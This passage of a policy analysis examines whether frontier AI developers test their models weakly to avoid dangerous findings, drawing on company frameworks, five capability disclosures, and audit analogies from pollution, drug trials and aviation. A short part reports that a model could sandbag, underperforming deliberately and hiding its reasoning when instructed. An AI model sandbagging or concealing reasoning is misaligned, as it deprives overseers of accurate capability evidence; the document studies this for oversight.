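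These conditions mean that the clause does not simply let OpenAI copy the least careful competitor. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was one of the parts of the framework that drew criticism. The clause also gives OpenAI a reason to look hard for danger in a rival's model, because finding it might lower OpenAI's own costs.

OpenAI may remove the clause when it rewrites the framework. It announced the rewrite in August 2026, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI had still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

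Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed a commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to Semafor, one executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

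Anthropic has argued publicly that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals: it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to build some of the strongest protections.

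Version 3.4 keeps some conditional promises to delay, but they cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic promises to delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. That delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if necessary to match competitors when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is adequately controlling the risk. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it leaves that decision to its judgement at the time.

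Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. This matters for testing because a developer can drop a promised testing period in the same way. Anthropic's case for the change would be easier to accept if the company had already had to choose between pausing and falling behind a careless rival.

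Neither company's policy calls for weaker tests, and looser requirements might encourage stronger tests, because a developer that need not pause has less to lose from a positive finding. In the stopping rule described earlier, suppose that C, the developer's loss from such a finding, falls from 30 to 10. The expected gain from another week of testing then rises from −2 to 0.2 × (20 − 10) = 2, so the developer would continue if it lost less than 2 from the delay. But looser requirements may also make a discovery less useful. If the remaining safeguards prevented only half of the harm, the discovery would save the developer 10 instead of 20, and the expected gain would be zero.

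Anthropic has since delayed a model without a binding pledge to do so. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this a precaution and said that no incident had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). The company planned to use the time to better protect its model weights and improve its alignment standards, but the reported plans do not include longer capability tests.

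## Cases in which developers reported dangerous capabilities at a cost to themselves

In five prominent cases between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI announced that a new model had, or might have, a dangerous capability, and accepted restrictions that a lower score would have avoided. These cases count against the suspicion that developers test weakly to avoid bad news, because developers who did so should rarely have any to report. How strongly they count depends on what the developer gave up because of each finding and what kind of testing produced it.

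### Two findings in biology

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which requires stricter safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. But according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on related tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested. The company could therefore no longer rule out that the model needed the stricter standard.

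After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had already decided to give its next most advanced model the extra protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. This removed much of the conflict of interest, because a low score on the capability tests would no longer have spared Anthropic the work of adding them. Anthropic describes the burdens as extra computing, security work and wrongly blocked requests. It added classifiers, which are separate models that read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block material on biological weapons, and expected them to need "moderate compute overhead". It also kept the option of dropping the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

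In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out long tasks, as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI admitted it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But it considered its previous models "already on the cusp" of the "High" threshold, and thought several small improvements could together move a model past it.

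OpenAI could have used the same results to defend the opposite verdict on ChatGPT agent. The model scored below the median expert at finding errors in laboratory procedures and no higher than earlier models on a virology test. SecureBio judged it roughly equal to o3 except on tasks that required combining many sources. It answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5.

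The effort to elicit the model's capabilities was moderate. OpenAI gave testers a version that rarely refused, but seven outside experts spent only three to five hours each with it. During some of SecureBio's tests, the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, apparently because its software had changed, and its scores fell below o3's. OpenAI published the problem and classified the model as High, though a developer that wanted to avoid that classification could have relied on the low scores.

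The High classification led OpenAI to make the product refuse suspicious requests and to add a system that flags others for expert review (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI could still launch the product. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the company for acting without definitive evidence, but *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the system card, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it had implemented the security controls required for a High model, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to check. It is therefore uncertain how much the classification burdened OpenAI. The burden was probably smaller when OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same classification in August, because it had already built the safeguards.

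### Three findings in hacking

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High capability in hacking, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. It first applied that classification in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model reached the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule out High capability.

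OpenAI had tested the model fairly hard, giving it 16 attempts at each simulated network and letting it condense its earlier work so that it could continue for longer. Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were less alarming. Irregular let the model take up to 1,000 turns per challenge in its main tests, and the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate set. OpenAI could have cited that failure as a reason to wait.

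*OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users the model immediately but delayed full access through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software. OpenAI also reserved the riskiest security uses for vetted professionals and offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. The delay to API access was probably a larger sacrifice than the credits, which pay for OpenAI's own service and so cost the company less than their face value.

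Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to around 40 organisations. Twelve of them belonged to Project Glasswing, a partnership for finding and fixing flaws in important software, to which Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits. Anthropic also lost any revenue from a general release in the meantime. Its finding also rested on demonstrated capabilities. Mythos Preview could often turn a software flaw into an attack that runs the attacker's own code, which earlier models rarely managed. It was also the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack.

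The last case is GPT-6 Astra, whose dangerous capabilities were uncertain at first and later demonstrated. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of preliminary tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in hacking, the highest in its framework. A model reaches this level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

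OpenAI then ran a harder test of Astra, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts set the model to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise but not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra broke into the browser, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. A company hoping for a low result could have dismissed the success and stopped there. OpenAI had Astra try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

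On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model two days later. Axios had earlier described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. OpenAI released Astra because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. How much even the most serious finding hurt OpenAI therefore depended on a second judgement that OpenAI also made.

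The finding's consequences for OpenAI are hard to separate from those of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) connects this pause to the attack, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the finding as reasons for slowing down, and says that securing the research environment caused "great cost and delays". The finding more clearly led OpenAI to pause some Astra work, delay parts of the release and monitor all internal use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that this kind of monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated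 to security.

These tests are good evidence that OpenAI doesn't always stop testing early. They provide less evidence about fine-tuning models for evaluation, because OpenAI describes using prompts and scaffolding and says further fine-tuning might reveal more.

### How "cannot rule out" changes the incentive

Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and, at first, Astra were all treated more strictly because a developer could not rule out a dangerous capability. Weak testing is less attractive under such a rule because it leaves more doubt after a negative result. In a hypothetical case, a model has a 30% chance of having crossed a threshold. A weak test detects a crossing 40% of the time, a thorough test detects it 90% of the time, and neither gives false alarms. After a negative result, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is still about 20% with the weak test, compared with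 about 4% with the thorough one.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous capability, which a weak test would miss 60% of the time and a thorough test 10% of the time. If only a detection triggers safeguards, the developer can release without them with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88% after the weak test and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73% after the thorough one. Testing weakly therefore raises the developer's chance of avoiding safeguards by 15 percentage points.

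Suppose the developer may skip the safeguards only if the remaining chance that the model has crossed the threshold is below 5%. After a clean weak test, that chance is 0.18/0.88, or about 20%, so the model needs safeguards whatever the test finds. After a clean thorough test, it is 0.03/0.73, or about 4%, so the developer can skip them. Only the thorough test therefore gives the developer a chance of an unrestricted release, and that chance is 73%.

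OpenAI applies the same idea to individual questions. When it compares a biology score with a threshold, it counts every refusal as a correct answer. Astra scored 63% on one multiple-choice test, but 90% with refusals counted this way, which is above the 80% threshold. This practice prevents a developer from getting a reassuring score by testing a model that refuses to answer.

A developer can also respond to the rule by accepting the safeguards and testing less, which is reasonable if the safeguards work. But it must still show that the model is below the next threshold, where the safeguards are more burdensome and the developer again benefits from a low score. Anthropic had to rule out that Opus 4 needed its Level 4 standard, and OpenAI had to rule out that Astra had Critical capability in biology.

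### Where the rule leaves discretion

The rule works only if the developer is honest about how good its tests are, because it replaces the temptation to test weakly with a temptation to overrate the test. In the example, a developer with the weak test could still pass the model by claiming that the test detects 90% of crossings, or that the chance of a crossing was only 8% before testing.

A developer also decides how many tests a model must pass before it is treated as having a dangerous capability. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI required the model to reach the thresholds on all three hacking tests before it would consider High capability possible. If weak elicitation gives a model that should reach all three an independent 20% chance of missing each one, the model will reach all three only 51% of the time. OpenAI was less demanding in biology, where it classified Astra as High after the model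 passed three of four tests.

Such a decision can be close, as it was for GPT-5.2-Codex, the model before GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* called GPT-5.2-Codex "very capable" in hacking but placed it below High, and OpenAI later explained that the model lacked the necessary consistency. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%, a difference of about three successes over three runs at each of 34 challenges. The gap was wider on simulated networks, where GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight of 15 and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12, so OpenAI had some basis for treating them differently. But Irregular found the two about equal at discovering and exploiting flaws, and a stricter reading of "cannot rule out" might have covered both.

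The contrast between ChatGPT agent and gpt-oss is more troubling. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High although it did about as well as o3 on many tests. In August it placed gpt-oss below High largely because it did no better than o3, which belonged to the generation OpenAI had just described as on the cusp of High. The cases did differ, since ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at combining sources, which SecureBio thought would help a malicious user. Still, OpenAI resolved doubt more cautiously for the model it could release with safeguards than for the one whose weights it wanted to publish, a pattern that a conflict of interest would also produce.

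Doubts about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, are harder to apply consistently. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag when told to, and concluded that it probably could not detect this reliably. Strictly applied, this finding would cast doubt even on the four low scores that kept Astra below Critical in biology. OpenAI did not extend the doubt to those scores. It had mostly seen Astra hide its reasoning when testers asked it to, and a rule that counted every conceivable doubt would classify every model as dangerous.

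### Whether a dangerous model is good advertising

Sceptics suggest that developers may instead make these announcements for publicity, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. OpenAI announced the GPT-5.3-Codex finding on the same day it claimed a lead in AI programming, and Goldman notes that both claims were based on the same abilities. If the publicity is worth more than the safeguards cost, C in the stopping rule becomes negative and the developer gains from finding a dangerous capability.

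The objection that developers exaggerate danger was made most strongly about Mythos Preview, because Anthropic presented it as too dangerous for general release. To test that claim, the research organisation Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into a single index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Much of the lead came from four sets of tests. One was Anthropic's own, but another belonged to the UK AI Security Institute, so the result does not depend only on Anthropic's claims.

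The index mostly measures how well a model exploits known flaws. Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding new ones, but Epoch AI was less convinced of that. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level, but the companies had also begun spending far more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

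OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to strengthen the objection. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the UK institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in two of ten runs, against three for Mythos. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, Anthropic had expected a lead of six to 18 months. OpenAI still offered GPT-5.5 to the public with strict guardrails, and gave vetted defenders a less restricted version.

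However, some of the early comparisons used a weaker internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and several benchmarks were too easy to separate the models. Epoch AI found that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better at developing attacks, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. The April version succeeded in three of ten attempts on a second simulated network, where no other model succeeded. Anthropic's finding was therefore largely true, although OpenAI's choice suggests that a company could respond to similar abilities with guardrails instead of withholding the model from the public.

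An accurate warning about a model's dangers can also help sell it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report that some Anthropic investors wanted the company's chief executive to talk less about danger. This is slight evidence that they did not think such talk increased sales. But they may have objected to his general predictions rather than to test results.

Publicity from reporting a dangerous capability probably helps a developer most when the capability is hacking, because the same skills help customers write and secure software. Few customers would choose ChatGPT agent because it might help a novice make a pathogen, so the biology findings are harder to explain as marketing. But those findings also did fairly little harm to a company that could add safeguards and launch anyway. Finding a dangerous capability hurts a developer most when the safeguards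 don't exist yet, when a rival is selling a similar model without the same limits, or when no safeguard would make the planned release acceptable, as with open weights.

### Findings that nobody reported

Outsiders can count the positive findings that developers announce, but not those they avoided by testing weakly or kept to themselves. Suppose ten models cross a threshold, and a positive finding would do the developer little harm in five cases and serious harm in the other five. If developers report all five of the less damaging findings but only one of the more damaging ones, the public sees six positive findings but not the other four. Developers would look candid even though they had missed or concealed most of the findings that would have seriously hurt them.

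The five known cases fit this pattern, but they are also consistent with developers reporting every dangerous capability they find. In all five, the developer kept the model on systems it controlled and could sell at least some access to it. A positive finding would probably have stopped the release of gpt-oss, and OpenAI's finding was negative.

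## What other industries show about tests paid for or run by the tested company

Researchers could estimate how many dangerous capabilities AI developers miss by retesting many of their models with better methods. Similar studies of factories and medicines have measured how much results change when the tested company chooses or pays the tester.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and most plants of the kind studied chose and paid their own auditors. An auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air and waste water.

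The system had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants in the control group reported paying only about 24,000 for an audit. Many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

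The trial covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
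- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also re-checked some plants still under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers found that 59% did.

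The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, which is what a conflict of interest would produce. Under the old system, 73% of their particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. If the plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the re-checks would have clustered there too.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting evidently continued, because 39% of the auditors' particle readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

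Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. Under the new system, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the four economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the control group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

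The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it acted on a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

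### Which parts of the reform mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together because they had too few plants to test each one alone, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Payment for accuracy started a year later. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when these payments began, with no similar jump in the control group. This suggests that the payments made auditors more accurate, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because the researchers did not randomise when the payments began.

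There is also tentative evidence that re-checks helped on their own. Audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old system after an unexpected re-check of one of their clients.

The rest of the case for keeping the parts together is reasoning about incentives. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can choose a lenient one. If the regulator assigns the auditor but the fee is too low, the auditor can't afford to take the measurements. If the fee is higher but there are no re-checks, the auditor may get more money for the same false report. These arguments are plausible and suggest that a regulator copying only one part may achieve little.

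In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors to plants at random across the state, so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited which plant. India's 2025 national rules are less strict. According to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), they forbid financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit, but let companies hire their own auditors and leave payment to later guidelines. Gujarat's old system also had formal safeguards, so there is reason to doubt that the national rules will be enough.

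A recent dispute over carbon offsets shows the value of re-checks that don't start from known failures. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles blamed financial incentives and unconscious bias for auditors' failure to guarantee the quality of offsets. Verra, which registers offset projects, replied in *Beyond the Headlines* that the two had picked 95 projects already known to overstate their credits, out of 2,485 on its register. Verra has an interest in defending its projects, but its objection is sound. A sample of known failures proves that auditors can miss overstated credits, but it can't show how often they do.

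The best-known comparisons between AI developers' scores and outsiders' scores have the same weakness, and their author calls them cherry-picked. The researchers who re-checked control plants in Gujarat didn't choose them fully at random either, because they gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new system. But they did not choose plants because they suspected false reports.

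### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

A company can also influence results without falsifying any measurements. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of drug and medical device studies, combined evidence from 75 papers, which covered more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than others to find that the product worked well (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). For example, if half of the other studies found that a product worked well, about 64% of sponsored studies would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

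Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. These measures cover, for instance, whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly, followed them up and reported the outcomes they had planned to report. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on these points and better on blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who receives which treatment. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often.

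A checklist of good practice can find faults in a published test, but a test may satisfy the whole checklist and still favour the company that paid for it. Judging AI tests by how well the developer documents them can therefore miss this bias.

Part of Cochrane's finding could have an innocent explanation, since companies may pay for trials of drugs they already have reason to think are good. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac, a rival's drug, in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without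 the manufacturer's involvement.

Most of this difference came from unpublished trials. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the manufacturer's drug did well. Oostrom found no sign that differences in dosage, length or patients explained the gap, although companies may have chosen other trial features that she could not observe. Her result fits Cochrane's, because a reader can check a published trial thoroughly without learning that the company ran others it didn't publish.

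The difference shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other habits in medical research were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole reduction. For AI, a useful equivalent would be a dated record of every planned test, including how long the developer intends to fine-tune the model. However, a developer could still plan too little fine-tuning.

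Drug trials also differ from dangerous-capability tests in what the company hopes to find. A manufacturer usually wants to show that its drug has an effect, and a careless trial may fail to do so. An AI developer with a conflict of interest wants to find nothing, so carelessness helps it. The closest medical comparison is a manufacturer's search for side effects, but Cochrane's estimate of bias in those results was based on only four papers and was compatible with a large bias in either direction. The research on drug trials is therefore good evidence that a funder can influence results, but it provides little evidence about whether companies test too weakly to discover harm.

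### Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX

An AI developer that reviews its own tests is more like an aircraft maker that certifies parts of its own aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of some manufacturers, including Boeing, do certification work on its behalf. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, and authorities grounded the aircraft for 20 months, according to Shepardson of Reuters. Investigators identified flight-control software called MCAS as a factor in both crashes.

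The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for approving the aircraft. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Its guidance also dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models, and communication gaps made matters worse. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that these failures led the agency to miss the software's flaws during certification in 2015 and 2016.

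The finding that everyone followed the process is the most relevant one for AI. A reviewer can complete every required step and still approve something dangerous if it relies on the company's account to understand the product. AI developers also release many models as updates to earlier ones, so a short review of the changes could miss a new danger in the same way.

The Senate Commerce Committee found more direct evidence of interference. Its staff investigated aviation safety for about 20 months after whistleblowers came forward. They found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, while the agency was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again. This happened after both crashes, when Boeing must have known that its conduct would attract attention. The committee also found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed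 the inspector general's review, so giving a test to a public agency doesn't guarantee independence either.

The 737 MAX is only one case, and people study it because it went wrong. It doesn't show how often delegated certification fails, or whether the FAA would have done better with its own staff. The inspector general recommended that the FAA improve its oversight of Boeing's delegated staff, and noted that the agency had taken steps to address concerns about undue pressure on them.

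### What carries over to AI

Re-checks worked well in Gujarat partly because pollution has a physical value that others can measure. The college staff used the same methods as the auditors at the same places in the plant, typically about ten days later. A single difference could be due to chance, but large differences in the same direction across many plants pointed to false reporting. An AI model's maximum ability has no agreed true value, so if outsiders get a higher score than the developer did, it may only be because they used a newer technique.

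An outsider re-checking an AI test might only repeat the developer's procedure exactly. This would catch an invented score or a lucky run, but it would miss fine-tuning that the developer ended too soon, because an outsider who stopped at the same point would get about the same score and appear to confirm the verdict.

A useful re-check would therefore need a larger budget than the developer's test, and the two sides would have to agree on which methods are allowed. They could limit the outsider to techniques that were public when the developer ran its test. Paying testers for accuracy is difficult for the same reason. If testers earn more when their scores match a second test, and that test is also weak, they can be paid more for scores that are wrong.

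Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms were active, and more of them wanted to join the new system than the researchers needed. AI developers, by contrast, hold most of the expertise and computing power needed to test their models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts in the field own shares in these companies. Choosing at random from three or four qualified evaluators would give a developer less room to shop around, but it might leave no good replacement if one of them had a conflict of interest.

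*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) adds that having a public body appoint private auditors could cause delays, and that these auditors might get less access to evidence than the public body would. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works. Longer assignments would suit AI testing, since an evaluator new to a company's systems could spend all of a short testing period learning them.

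Despite these differences, the lesson about who chooses and pays the tester probably applies to AI. A tester who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client, whether the test measures pollution or software, and even when there is no true value to measure. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) therefore recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Both works rely on that experience, so they do not provide separate evidence that the reform would work in AI.

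The 80% reduction in false reports is a poor guide to how much AI testing might improve. A Gujarat auditor stood to lose a client worth about $480 a year, so a pay difference of $350 between the most and least accurate auditors was a serious incentive. A developer testing its own model may have a product launch at stake, and no bonus for its testers would change the company's interest in the result. Accurate reports also led plants to cut pollution because a regulator had set the limits and could shut plants down. AI developers mostly set their own capability thresholds, so a more accurate score may change little unless the company has to act on it.

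Random assignment and central payment can't make a developer's own employees independent. The 737 MAX case suggests protecting such employees from pressure, though it doesn't show how well this works. A tester who thinks a model needs another month of fine-tuning should be able to tell someone outside the launch team without risking their job, and that person needs enough access to check the claim.

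## Sign-off by teams inside the company

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have people outside the launch team review a model's tests before a major release. These reviewers work for the company too. Their sign-off is most useful if they would notice that a team had stopped testing too soon and could make that team continue.

### Who reviews and who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation on two reports, one on what the model can do and one on its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general required, as a condition of the company's restructuring, that the board committee overseeing these decisions be able to halt a release. But directors are unlikely to learn that a team cut its fine-tuning short unless someone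 who knows tells them.

The leadership of the advisory group rotates every year. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes the company as saying in April 2025 that this balances continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". Rotation makes a chair less likely to grow used to weak tests, but a chair who expects to rejoin another team the next year has some reason not to upset the people running the launches.

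OpenAI has also changed who does the work beneath the group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate areas such as biology and hacking. OpenAI says its research leaders in these areas all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

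The Next Web makes a fair case for each view of the change. A central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers understand the models better. This is an advantage for elicitation, because the people who trained a model are best able to fine-tune it. But no single team now sees all the results, and some of the specialists may work beside colleagues who are waiting to release a model. Frequent changes of leadership don't help either. OpenAI reassigned one head of Preparedness in July 2024, his successor had left the post by April 2025, and a later head held it for about five months in 2026.

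Anthropic has one team criticise another's work. It described the process most clearly in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025. The company's Frontier Red Team wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and a separate Alignment Stress-Testing team commented on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then decided together which safeguards the model needed. The October 2024 version of the policy required them to inform two bodies of a decision to deploy before acting on it. These were the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to have no financial stake in the company.

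This is closer to an independent check than a committee of executives is. But a team that comments on a report can only point out that a method is missing. It can't tell how many points the method would have added unless it has the time and computing power to try it. The Responsible Scaling Officer is not neutral either, since in 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. The policy also had him receive anonymous staff reports that the company had broken its own rules, though complaints about his own conduct could go to the board separately.

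Google DeepMind relies on standing committees. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company tests its models for early signs that they are nearing a capability threshold. When a model shows these signs, staff write a plan for dealing with the danger, and one or more internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, review and approve it. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 also describes tests that a group outside the model's development team runs to inform release decisions. However, the councils get involved mainly after a test has found warning signs, so they might never see a score that is low because of weak elicitation.

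None of the three companies is known to require a named person to certify that elicitation was adequate. Reviewers approve a conclusion about the model, and the quality of the test is one of many things they may consider. A certificate would only help if it were specific. A colleague could check a statement that the last two rounds of training together added less than one point, whereas "We made a significant effort" is too vague to commit the signer to much.

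In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated purpose. This would move the review further ahead of the launch date. The people who want to proceed would also have to support an upper-bound claim, instead of merely reporting that a test had found nothing. But the company would still judge its own argument, and it would lose more by stopping a large training run than by postponing a launch by a week. It could therefore be more tempted to accept a weak safety case than it is now to accept a low score.

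### Skill and shared interests

Employees are probably the best people to fine-tune a model for a dangerous-capability test, because they have the system that trained it, early checkpoints to practise on, and more computing power than almost any outsider.

Many people on these teams own shares in the company, and all of them work to its launch dates. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October. According to the letter, two employees warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

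The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times, so their letter is not independent evidence for it. They add that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter of theirs, on 31 August, did not mention the warnings. The employees complained about monitoring, which is a different problem from weak elicitation. But if the account is right, the executives responded to a request for more careful testing by citing the schedule, and a tester who asked for another month of fine-tuning could expect a similar answer.

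### Ways to make the reviewers more independent

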